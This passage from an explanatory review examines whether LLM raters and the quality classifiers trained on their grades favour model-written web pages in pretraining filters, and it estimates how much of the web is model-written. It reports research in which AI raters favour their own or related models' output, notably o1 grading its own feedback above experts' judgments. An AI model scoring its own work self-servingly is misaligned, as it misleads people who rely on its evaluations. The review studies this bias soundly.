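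The team repeated the test on 90 research proposals that another model had first rewritten in a more uniform style. The label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1, so its effect was not just general leniency.

Web pages seldom carry such labels. A chatbot's stock phrase left in by accident might act as one, though a competent rater would probably give the page a lower score for it. The labels also distinguished the rater only from other models, not from people, so they don't show how a rater would score a page if told that it was model-written.

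If self-recognition is the main cause, the problem for a filter is smaller. A rater would favor its own pages but not those of other models, and the term f × s would stay small as long as no single model dominates the web. However, Pombal and colleagues found that most raters were also lenient toward models from the same family, and they point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on one another's output. A preference that extends to related models could therefore affect a large part of the model-written web, though how far it extends is unknown.

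### Polish, length and the grading scheme

The grading scheme itself could also favor model-written text, even if no language model does the grading, because such text is usually tidy, correctly spelled, explicit about its structure and formal in tone.

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reports that human readers scored model-written essays above student essays. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays, six by students and 24 by four models, on 16 criteria totaling 100 points. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44. When essays meant for the same school level were paired, the model's essay scored higher in 47 of 48 pairs.

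Spelling norms and a suitably formal register accounted for 8.19 points of the gap, or 44.7%. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling. The students averaged 4.44 points for creativity of content, while the models ranged from 0.56 to 2.78. The students also scored higher on natural Korean phrasing. The readers agreed poorly with one another on creativity and phrasing, so the students' lead on both is uncertain.

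This is a small study with fairly old models. The readers had helped design the scoring scheme after learning who wrote an earlier batch of essays, and they guessed at authorship as they graded. Still, the breakdown of the points shows how a total score can reward form. The FineWeb-Edu prompt also adds up points, and it gives none for originality. A model-written page could earn the points for style by meeting the criteria. Whether style should earn points depends on whether tidy prose makes better training data, which essay grades cannot show.

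The gap between models and students shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high school level, though there were only two student essays per level. Many people who write explanations for the web are adults, some of them professionals, and the models' advantage over them could be slight or absent.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), a study of teaching feedback, offers the most useful comparison between human and machine grading. The study collected 90 answers from an introductory programming course, in which students explained in plain English what a piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments on the answers, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote 90. Three researchers scored all the comments without knowing the source. They gave up to 2 points for each of five criteria: praise for what was right, identification of an error,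 useful guidance, not giving the answer away, and a conversational tone. Then o1 scored the comments the same way.

The researchers themselves rated o1 above the average assistant, giving it a mean of 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.9 for the assistants. The assistants' individual means ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, and two of them scored higher than o1. o1 was more consistent than the assistants as a group, with 79% of its comments scoring 8 or more, compared with 62% of theirs.

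When o1 did the grading, it scored its own comments higher than the researchers had and the assistants' comments lower, which widened the gap between them. General leniency cannot explain this, because a lenient grader would have raised the assistants' scores too. Part of o1's advantage was earned, at least in the judgment of three experts, but its own grading added to that advantage undeservedly.

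The design resembles page grading in that it compared human writing with model writing, had the rater score one text at a time, and added the points into a total. But o1 was grading its own writing, so the undeserved part of the scores could reflect self-preference, a general preference for model-written text, or both.

Chen, Haldar and colleagues also review an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 graded programming feedback by GPT-3.5 more favorably than human experts did. GPT-4 was not grading its own text, although the same company built both models. The experiment included no human-written feedback for comparison, so GPT-4 may have been lenient in general.

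Length may contribute to the high ratings, but the evidence is mixed. In the feedback study, o1's comments averaged 61 words, while five of the nine assistants averaged fewer than 23. Across the ten writers, the researchers tended to give longer comments higher marks (a correlation of 0.50), but ten writers are too few to rule out chance. The assistant who wrote the most, at 83 words, scored below the model. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference grew with the length of the rater's own answer on code and medical questions. They suggest that longer answers are harder to check, which would connect length to the problem of raters working beyond their ability.

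Human readers do not always prefer model-written text. Chen, Haldar and colleagues describe one study in which 16 educators, most of them very experienced and all recently trained in giving feedback, wrote comments on school essays that were rated above GPT-3.5's on four of five criteria. In another, readers found GPT-3.5's feedback on a physics question more helpful than human feedback and equally correct, but the human feedback was mostly shorter. The model's advantage depends heavily on which model is used, who the human writers are and how much effort they put in.

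### From paired answers to single pages

Most of this research has a rater compare two answers to the same question. A rater of crawled web pages sees one page at a time, without a question or a second answer to compare, which should weaken the bias. Pombal and colleagues tried several ways of grading on the formatting task and found that self-preference was clearly strongest in direct comparisons. It was weaker when raters marked separate criteria or gave one overall score, with little difference between those two methods. They suggest that a model can pick out its own answer more easily when it sees two side by side.

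Crawl pages also differ in subject, unlike two answers to the same question, so a preference for model-written style would explain less of the variation in the pages' grades. The preference would matter most when ranking pages on the same topic and for pages near the filter's threshold.

The short justification that FineWeb-Edu's rater writes before its total score is not much protection against bias, because the evidence that reasoning helps is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict made raters less likely to favor their own wrong answers, and the reduction was largest in models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues, using a stricter control, found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and made some Qwen models more biased. When Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on the formatting task, self-preference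 did not fall.

On the medical questions, whose criteria cover both accuracy and communication quality, self-preference was no stronger for communication quality than for accuracy, although it was stronger for some topics, such as emergency referrals. This is partial evidence that vaguer criteria, such as those about clarity and style, do not lead to more bias. When a prompt like FineWeb-Edu's results in higher scores for model-written pages, the more likely reason is therefore that those pages meet its stylistic criteria, rather than self-preference.

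Of the proposed causes, familiarity and polish are the most likely to apply to crawled web pages, because neither requires the rater to have written the page. The evidence for polish is direct, but it comes from human readers and a handful of essays. The evidence for familiarity comes from raters comparing one model's answer with another's. To measure g, a rater would have to grade human pages and pages by unrelated models on the same subjects, one at a time and using the filter's prompt. People would also have to grade the same pages without knowing their source.

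## How quality classifiers score model-written text, and whether the scores are deserved

A rater's preference for model-written text affects a corpus only if the classifier that scores the crawl learns that preference. Researchers can test this by having a model rewrite a page without changing its content, then scoring both versions with the classifier.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open chat model, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing, change only style and formatting, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and with Nvidia's two regression models, which use the same embedding but were trained on other raters' grades.

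| Classifier (and its rater) | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly admitted at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (Llama 3) | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia (Mixtral) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia (Nemotron-4) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

For FineWeb-Edu, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give 6% in the body and about 7% in the abstract. They may have taken the abstract's figure from the Mixtral classifier, or reached it by counting pages whose classification changed in either direction.

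An increase of 0.30 on a five-point scale can matter because few web pages score near 3, and FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8% of FineWeb's tokens. If it also keeps about 8% of pages, and few of those fall below the threshold after rewriting, then an additional 6% of all pages passing would raise the total share to roughly 14%. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't say how many pages fell below the threshold.

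The three classifiers were trained on the same sample of pages and give the original pages almost identical average scores, so the difference between an increase of 0.30 and one of 0.43 probably comes from the raters' grades. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest average increase but did worst at a threshold of 4, where it let through about 1% of the rewritten pages. This matters for pipelines that repeat their top-scoring pages.

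Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb into 26 subject areas, took 20,000 pages from each, and ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on the original and rewritten versions. The rewritten pages had a higher average score in all 26 areas. In books and literature, a rewritten page at the 25th percentile scored nearly as high as the median original.

One example is a customer's review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version reports the same facts about steeping times and sweetness in the third person, under a heading about preparing a notable cup of tea. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, high enough to enter the corpus. A blog post inviting readers to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, which is still too low. A classroom exercise on binary code went from 4.17 to 4.15. Three examples prove little, but they fit the idea that rewriting can raise the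 scores of informal pages the most and those of pages already written as lessons hardly at all.

### What else the rewriting changed

The two versions differ in more than authorship. Web pages carry image credits, advertisements and requests for comments, and a rewrite tends to remove or tidy these. If the classifier scores a page higher because the clutter is gone, that part of the increase is reasonable.

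Rewriting can also change what falls inside the classifier's 512-token window. A Wikipedia article normally opens by naming and defining its subject, so a rewritten page may define its subject in the first sentence even if the original took several paragraphs to do so. A shorter rewrite would also fit more of the page into the window. The instructions limited changes in length to 10%, but the paper does not report the rewrites' lengths, so condensing may explain a small part of the increase.

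Qwen did not always follow the rule against adding content. It ended the binary-code exercise with a new sentence recommending the resource to educators. The exercise's score did not go up, although one would expect such a sentence to raise the score from an educational classifier.

Style is the most serious confound because every rewrite was in Wikipedia style. If a person had rewritten the tea review in that style, its score might have gone up just as much. The experiment included no human rewrites in Wikipedia style and no model rewrites in other styles, so it cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of style. It provides good evidence that presentation affects the classifiers' scores when the facts stay nearly the same, but only weak evidence that model authorship does.

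For the corpus the distinction matters less, because a classifier that rewards a style common in model output favors model-written pages either way.

### Wikipedia does not score highest

A comparison in *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French AI company Pleias and several universities, suggests that Wikipedia itself does not score very high, so encyclopedic style does not fully explain the scores. The paper introduces SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Most of the corpus consists of questions, each followed by notes that reason toward an answer and then the answer.

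The team ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 100 English documents from each of six corpora:

| Corpus | Contents | Mean score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | Model-written questions, reasoning and answers | 2.23 (2.10 to 2.35) |
| Nemotron-CC | Its high-quality portion | 1.72 (1.56 to 1.88) |
| FineWiki | Wikipedia articles | 1.64 (1.49 to 1.79) |
| Common Corpus | Openly licensed texts, including cultural heritage and scientific papers | 1.49 (1.36 to 1.62) |
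| FinePDFs | PDF documents | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.49) |
| FineWeb | Cleaned web pages | 1.21 (1.09 to 1.33) |

This comparison used few documents, but its FineWeb average is close to the 1.19 that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found on a sample a thousand times larger. Wikipedia articles score only 0.43 points higher than ordinary web pages and average well under the threshold of 3. SYNTH draws on the same encyclopedia but scores 0.59 points higher than Wikipedia, so something other than encyclopedic style must be raising its scores.

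Model authorship is one of several possible reasons SYNTH outscored FineWiki. SYNTH draws mainly on articles that Wikipedia's editors have listed as vital, which cover subjects such as those taught in school, whereas FineWiki covers all of Wikipedia, including a great many articles on minor places and people. SYNTH also uses a question-and-answer format and spells out its reasoning, and the FineWeb-Edu prompt mentions both exercises with solutions and detailed reasoning. Human-written questions and answers based on the same vital articles might have scored as high.

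The team also scored documents differently from FineWeb-Edu, averaging the scores of up to four consecutive 512-token windows instead of using only the first. The averages represent whole documents better, but they don't show what share of pages would pass the filter. Nemotron-CC's second place is weak evidence of how authorship affects scores, because Nvidia picked those documents partly with classifiers of the same kind.

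### Model-written comments get no advantage

Models can also write text that doesn't read like a textbook. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 35 models from nine providers write comments on nearly 7,500 YouTube videos. They compared these with about a million human comments on the same videos, posted in 2018 and 2019, before chatbots could have written them. Single comments are too short to grade as pages, so the team combined them into longer documents and applied the kind of filters developers use on web text. They then scored the documents that passed with Nvidia's Nemotron-4 classifier.

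The classifier gave similarly low educational scores to comments written by people and by models. It can respond to how a text is written, since it scored Wikipedia-style rewrites 0.41 points higher than the originals. That advantage almost disappeared here, where models imitated casual comments and were compared with human comments of similar length.

The imitation was imperfect, so the classifier had a difference to respond to. Two people rated sets of ten comments for naturalness without knowing their source. They gave the human comments 4.28 out of 5, comments by a single model 2.74, and comments by the best combination of several models 3.60. If the classifier responded to model authorship itself, its scores for comments that readers found this unnatural should probably have shown it.

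There is a floor effect, though. A thread of reactions to a phone review contains almost nothing educational, and when every score is close to the bottom, a preference for one kind of author is hard to detect. The earlier filters also discarded documents whose perplexity under GPT-2 was unusually high or low, which may have removed the most machine-like ones. Tripto and colleagues published this comparison only as a graph, where a reader could easily miss a difference of a tenth of a point.

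### A preference that comes from the embedding

A classifier could also favor model-written pages because of its embedding, whatever the rater thought of them. The best evidence on this comes from research on search. A dense retriever is a search system that turns the query and every passage into embeddings and ranks the passages by how well they match the query. In the simplest version,

relevance = q · e(passage)

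where q is the embedding of the query. The FineWeb-Edu classifier computes w · e(page) + b, which has the same form. Mathematically it works like a search engine that runs one fixed query, w, against the whole web. If an embedding puts model-written passages closer to the queries they answer, it may well put model-written pages closer to w too.

Earlier research found that dense retrievers favor model-written passages over human ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, investigated what causes this preference. They used two collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NQ320K (questions people typed into a search engine), each in its original form and in a version that Llama 2 had rewritten. They pooled both versions of every passage and recorded which version of the right passage the retriever ranked first.

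Retrievers typically learn in two stages, first from large amounts of text without human relevance judgments, and then from questions paired with relevant passages, often from a large public collection called MS MARCO. The table gives the results on NQ320K for one retriever, Contriever, after different kinds of second-stage training. The figures are roughly the percentage of queries for which each version came first.

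| Second-stage training | Human version first | Llama 2 version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| MS MARCO | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| NQ320K, human passages | 41.7 | 14.6 |
| NQ320K, the same passages rewritten by Llama 2 | 22.1 | 36.7 |

Training on MS MARCO shifted the preference from mildly pro-human to clearly pro-model, while training on the original NQ320K passages made it strongly pro-human. So an embedding can favor either kind of text. It's no surprise that training on Llama 2 text would teach a retriever to prefer Llama 2 text. The MS MARCO result is more surprising because that collection predates modern chatbots, and Xion and Nejdl leave open why it has this effect.

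The team calls the shift toward model-written text after MS MARCO training consistent, which is a little too strong. They tested four retrievers on two collections. Before this training, the retriever ranked the model-written version first more often than the human-written one in four of the eight cases, and afterward it did so in seven. But in three of the eight cases, the training weakened an existing preference for model-written text, and in one of those three it slightly reversed the preference. Two of the retrievers also became much worse at search. On SciFact, they had ranked either version of the right passage first for nearly half of the queries before the training, but did so for under 10% afterward. The results for Contriever are the most trustworthy because the team used a public version trained by others.

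The Llama 2 passages were also shorter, by 13% on average in NQ320K, and earlier research found that retrievers are sensitive to length. But length can't explain why the preference reverses when the training data changes and the passages stay the same.

Perplexity doesn't seem to explain it either. Xion and Nejdl attached a word-prediction layer to the trained retrievers and checked whether the passage a retriever scored as more predictable also ranked higher. For Contriever on SciFact, this happened in 42.2% of pairs before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after, both slightly below chance. These results don't support familiarity, which Wataoka and colleagues proposed as the reason raters favor some answers. The test is rather rough, though, because the prediction layer came from the original BERT model and the retriever's internal representations had changed since then.

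Xion and Nejdl did not test the Snowflake model that FineWeb-Edu uses, so applying their result to web filters is an inference. A classifier also has some protection that a search engine lacks, because its weights are fitted to a rater's grades. If the embedding made model-written pages look better than the rater judged them, the regression could learn to correct for it, but only if its training examples included a fair number of model-written pages. A sample from early 2024 may not have had enough.

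### Do people agree with the scores?

A high score could be deserved if people applying the same criteria agree with it, or if the page makes better training data. Developers care mostly about training, but agreement with people is easier to check.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students grade each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of FineWeb-Edu's rater. This is a large difference, since most web documents score between 0 and 2. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that much of the problem lies in the rater's grades, before any classifier is trained on them.

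The 100 documents behind this figure are far from typical, and the way they were chosen creates part of the gap. The team started with the pages whose scores changed most with rewriting, then chose documents so that each grade from the rater was equally common. In an invented example, suppose that documents of this kind deserve 1.5 on average, and that the rater is right on average but noisy, so that only 70% of a grade's distance from 1.5 is real. Documents spread evenly over grades 0 to 5 have an average grade of 2.5, but perfectly accurate people would give them an average of 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 2.2. A rater with no bias would then appear 0.3 points too generous.

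It is also unclear whether the students graded the original pages or the rewrites. If they graded the rewrites, the gap might reflect the rater's preference for Wikipedia style. If they graded the originals, the gap shows only that Llama gives higher scores than a group of students. A rater that raises every page's score equally lets more pages past a fixed threshold, but it doesn't change their ranking or favor one kind of page. To show an undeserved preference, the students would have had to grade both versions of each page, and the gap between Llama's scores and theirs would have to be wider for the rewrites.

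### Does rewritten text make better training data?

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) directly measured how useful model-rewritten text is for training. The team, which includes several of FineWeb's developers, used small language models to rewrite web pages in different formats. They trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset for 21 billion tokens, then tested it on 12 tasks covering knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

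Unless noted otherwise, half of the training mixture was rewritten versions of FineWeb pages with an educational score of 4 or 5. The other half was original FineWeb pages with the same scores. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, did the rewriting.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rewritten as math problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
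| Rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Rewritten as lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM web pages, not rewritten | 13.77 |
| Rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| FineWeb pages scoring 4 or 5, not rewritten | 11.82 |
| Rewritten as textbook-like passages | 11.81 |
| SYNTH | 10.03 |
| FineWeb pages scoring 0 or 1, not rewritten | 8.83 |

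When the team repeated some runs with different random seeds, scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so most of the larger gaps are real.

Wikipedia-style rewriting fell short of DCLM, but it gained 1.32 points over its source pages, which are the fairer comparison. A classifier that scores a page higher after such a rewrite is therefore at least partly right. Textbook-like passages gained nothing over their source pages, even though the FineWeb-Edu prompt uses a textbook as its standard. Rewriting the material as problems, tables, or questions and answers helped most, while prose that merely sounds more educational seems to help much less.

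The team also had Gemma rewrite pages scoring 0 or 1 as tutorials, which is closer to what Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did, since most of their pages scored low. A mixture of these tutorials and high-scoring originals reached 12.99, better than the 11.82 from high-scoring originals alone. So a model can turn a poor page into useful training data, and the rewritten page deserves some of its higher score.

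How far the scores are deserved depends on the tests. Most of the tests consist of questions, and text in question form gives a model practice at answering. Niklaus and colleagues warn about this and distinguish the general quality of data from its resemblance to the test format. The table format added 18.72 points on SQuAD v2, a reading test, but on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 7.66 against DCLM's 9.25. A developer who cared mainly about common sense would therefore rank the data differently.

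The value of a model-written page also depends on what else is in the corpus. Models trained on tutorials alone scored 12.32, two points lower than when half the training data was original web text. The drop was similar for lists of frequently asked questions. A classifier scores each page separately, so its score doesn't reflect how many similar pages the corpus already contains.

A quality classifier can't detect repetition between pages. When Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriters of similar size, data from SmolLM2, an open model from Hugging Face, gave better results than data from Alibaba's Qwen 3 (16.55 against 14.49, averaged over four formats). Yet all 1,000 of the Qwen outputs examined followed the instructions for math problems, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Qwen's outputs were much more alike, with 115 of them opening in identical words, whereas SmolLM2's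 most common opening appeared three times. The team attributes Qwen's worse result to this sameness, though SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks may also be part of the reason.

All of this text came from developers who chose the source pages, wrote the prompts and wanted good training data. People who publish model-written pages on the web want other things, such as advertising income or a place in search results, and they may not start from a reliable source. The experiments show that model-written text can deserve a high score, but they did not test whether the model-written pages in a crawl do.

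### Why SYNTH does poorly in one study and well in another

SYNTH had the highest educational score of the six corpora, but models trained on it did worse than models trained on any other corpus that Niklaus and colleagues tested, except FineWeb's lowest-scoring pages. This looks like a clear case of an undeserved score. *It's All Training* reports the opposite ranking, however, with SYNTH far ahead of its competitors. The studies differ in nearly every respect:

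| | Niklaus and colleagues | *It's All Training* |
|---|---|---|
| Main competitors | DCLM and other web corpora | Wikipedia articles and educational PDFs |
| Model size | 1.2 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
| Training length | 21 billion tokens | 158 billion tokens |
| Test format | Three worked examples, then text to complete | Chat questions without examples |
| Result for SYNTH | 10.03 | 42.2% on multiple choice, 24.3% on open questions |
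| Result for the best competitor | 13.77 | 26.1% on multiple choice, 13.5% on open questions |

The Pleias study used weaker baselines. Its Wikipedia corpus has only about 9 billion tokens, so the model trained on it about 17 times. The team did not compare SYNTH with DCLM or FineWeb-Edu.

The tests also suited SYNTH better. Its documents are questions with answers, so a model trained on it can answer chat questions right away. The other two models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until the team trained them on about 100 million more tokens, and even then they stayed at chance on MMLU. The 16-point gap on multiple-choice questions therefore largely reflects whether a model can take such a test. The open questions are more informative, and SYNTH led the educational PDFs by 10.8 points on them.

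Niklaus and colleagues' setup may have put SYNTH at a disadvantage. The reasoning in SYNTH uses a shorthand with special symbols, and the Pleias team gave these symbols their own entries in the model's vocabulary. Niklaus and colleagues used the standard Llama 3.2 vocabulary, which would probably split many of the symbols into several meaningless pieces. SYNTH also covers a limited set of articles, and the Pleias team acknowledges that its models lag on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

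Both results can be correct. SYNTH is probably excellent data for a small model that has to answer encyclopedic questions in a chat, but probably worse than well-filtered web pages for general web knowledge. An educational score of 2.23 can't reflect this difference, because the score doesn't depend on what the developer wants the model to do.

In a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on SYNTH, models trained on FineWeb pages that scored 4 or 5 for educational value did much better than models trained on pages that scored 0 or 1 (11.82 against 8.83). The score therefore measures something useful, but models trained on DCLM's pages, which a different classifier chose, beat those trained on the top-scoring FineWeb pages by nearly two points.

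### What filters trained on examples select

DCLM's classifier learned from examples of good text instead of grades. In *The data-quality illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple (2025) built filters of this kind with several reference sets of good text, then trained models on the pages that passed. The reference sets included OpenOrca, a collection of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the combination of OpenHermes and ELI5 that DCLM uses.

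If the classifier works perfectly and sees equal numbers of reference texts and ordinary web pages, a page's score is

score = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

where p_ref is how common such a page is in the reference set and p_web is how common it is on the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. To score well, a page has to resemble the reference set and also be unlike the ordinary web.

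In the team's experiments, stricter filtering therefore often made models worse at predicting the reference text itself, even though it generally improved their accuracy on the easier ARC science questions. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted OpenOrca less well than a model trained on the unfiltered web. The filter selects for the part of the reference set that differs most from ordinary web pages, so it can use chatbot answers as its examples of good text without filling the corpus with text that resembles those answers as a whole. When the team split another reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten tiers by score, stricter filtering improved the models' predictions only on the high-scoring tiers.

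That part of the reference set was also closest to the benchmark, which explains why the filters improve test results. Nait Saada and colleagues doubt that the score measures general quality. To test this, they made text of known quality by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Models trained on clean text predicted even the shuffled text better than models trained on shuffled text did, presumably because clean text is easier to learn from. The researchers argue that any real scale of quality should show this pattern, but data sorted by the classifiers' scores did not. They conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

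This standard is arguably too high. A developer who wants a model to do well on science questions gets what the filter is meant to provide, whether or not the score measures quality. The analysis also covers only classifiers trained on examples. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on grades, so the formula does not describe it. Still, the finding that style and topic matter a great deal agrees well with the rewriting experiment.

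For filters like DCLM's, the formula implies that the score of model-written text depends on how common such text was on the web when the developer collected the ordinary examples. In an invented example, the classifier goes by style alone, and a chatbot-like style makes up 20% of the reference set and 1% of the web. A page in that style then scores 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 0.95. If the style grows to 10% of the web and the developer trains a new classifier on fresh pages, the score falls to about 0.67, because the style is less distinctive of the reference set. If the developer keeps using the old classifier, pages in that style still score about 0.95, however common they become.

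## How much model-written text the web holds, and how filtering changes its share

Web crawls now contain enough model-written text for a classifier's preference to matter. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that language models had generated or edited text on about 24% of pages in the last snapshot. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

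The share varies a great deal with the kind of page:

| Kind of page, August 2026 | Estimated share with generated or edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| On the best-linked domains | 11.6% |
| On the least-linked domains | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The best-linked domains are about 900 platforms and institutions, such as the Internet Archive and the European Union. The least-linked are mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. Differences in language, length and domain type explain very little of the gap in model-written text between the two groups. When both groups have the same mix of these characteristics, the model-written share is 11.1% for the best-linked domains and 26.7% for the least-linked.

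FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores English pages, so the English figure of 32.8% is a better starting point for it than the overall 24%. Long pages contain model-written text more often than short ones, so pages with such text probably hold more than 24% of the crawl's words.

### How far to trust the detectors

Nobody knows who wrote a random web page, so all these figures depend on detectors, which make two kinds of error. They flag some human text and miss some model-written text. If p is the true share, s the fraction of model-written pages that a detector catches, and q the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is

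f = p·s + (1 − p)·q

and solving for p gives

p = (f − q) / (s − q)

Visokay and colleagues relied mainly on Open Pangram, a small language model that the detection company Pangram trained to recognize AI-generated and AI-edited text. To measure how often it wrongly flags human-written pages, they ran it on web crawls from before 2022, when capable chatbots did not yet exist. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These flags were almost certainly errors, because Pangram's newer commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from the same crawls.

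The team measured s on text known to come from language models. Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully generated English text, but only 36% of generated text in other languages. The team's full statistical model corrects the counts on the same principle as the formula, but it also lets the error rates vary between kinds of page and adds a second detector.

The result depends heavily on s, the detector's sensitivity. Under the simple formula, a true share of 32.8% means that the detector flags roughly 27% of English pages. The same 27% would imply a true share of 26% if the detector caught 90% of model-written pages, and 40% if it caught only 60%. The published interval for English pages, 32.2% to 33.4%, therefore looks much too narrow. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that, for crawls after 2021, their data can't separate a change in the detector's sensitivity from a change in the amount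 of model-written text. Their model assumes that sensitivity stays near its benchmark value, but most of the benchmark text for Open Pangram came from 2023 models. If text from current models is harder to detect, the true share is higher than the estimate.

The second detector, Binoculars, adds little information. It scores a text by how predictable it is to language models. It did well on some benchmarks, but in the fitted model it flagged human-written and model-written web pages at almost the same rate.

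The estimate also counts pages that a person wrote and a model only touched up. When the team tested Pangram's detectors on essays with a known amount of model writing, the detectors flagged a quarter or more of the essays that were less than a quarter model-written. So the share of pages that a model generated or substantially rewrote may be lower than 24%, though the estimate also likely undercounts text from newer models.

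### Why other counts range from 7% to 50%

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. The detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026, less than a third of the English figure from Visokay and colleagues, who used the same detector and archive a month later.

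Detection errors explain only part of this. Pew Research Center, which published the study, says that the figures are uncorrected and that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With a false-positive rate q of 1% and a detection rate s of 72.5%, the formula corrects 10% to 12.6%. The correction should probably be somewhat larger, since Pew used a stricter cutoff, which misses more machine-written pages.

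The choice of pages and text probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and kept only pages where it ran to at least 500 characters, about 58% of what Common Crawl had captured. The Pew team used Common Crawl's own plain-text version, which also includes menus and footers. If none of the excluded pages contained model-written text, an English share of 32.8% would fall to about 19% of all captures. The two estimates would still differ, and neither study breaks down the remaining gap. Pipelines such as FineWeb strip menus and drop very short pages before scoring, so the higher figure better describes a quality classifier's input. Still, 10% is a reasonable low case.

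A third study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, counts only new articles. Graphite, a marketing firm that specializes in search, took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran three commercial detectors on them and averaged the results. By early 2025 about half of new articles were mainly model-written, and the share has stayed there since. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT. On 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models, each detector missed under 2% on average. Graphite did not test the detectors on model drafts that a person had edited.

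*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts whole sites whose prose is mostly model-written. It scored 15 pages per site with Binoculars and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores, so that a few misjudged pages would not decide the result. In tests, the classifier mislabeled 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of mostly model-written ones. It also flagged almost no sites where a model had only polished human text, whereas Open Pangram often flagged such text.

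| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Sites sampled from 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% |
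| He and Govindan | Sites sampled from January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

The 20.9% seems to describe new sites, since He and Govindan date each site by its earliest sampled page, and only 2,839 sites fall in that period. The share had peaked at 25.0% in the first half of 2025. They suspect it fell because their detector misses newer models' output, and their own tests support this. The detector caught none of the 67 sites they made in September 2026 with the commercial builder Wix, and none of the sites they generated with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. They treat all their figures as lower bounds.

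The model-written share is higher in counts of new material because most of the web is old. A crawl mixes this year's articles with pages from 2012, which no chatbot can have written. The Pew team's 35% is lower than Graphite's 50% partly because it covers everything since November 2022, including the first months, when few people used chatbots to write. Its sample is also unusual because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date.

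The model-written share of all pages can rise even if the share of new articles holds steady. If half of the pages published each month are model-written, the share of all pages moves toward half as new ones accumulate. That doesn't by itself explain why the rise has sped up, but sites that switch to models also seem to publish more. He and Govindan found that, after ChatGPT's release, the Internet Archive captured new pages from the median machine-dominated site in their search sample at 2.3 times the earlier rate. For other sites, the rate fell to 0.7 times the earlier one. Site owners can also have a model rewrite existing pages.

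Site counts also differ because they count a site once, whether it has 15 pages or 26,000, and leave out a newspaper that publishes some model-written articles. One owner in the study ran 18 machine-dominated sites with more than 290,000 posts in total. Quality classifiers score pages, so the share of pages is the relevant measure for them.

### What a filter does to the share

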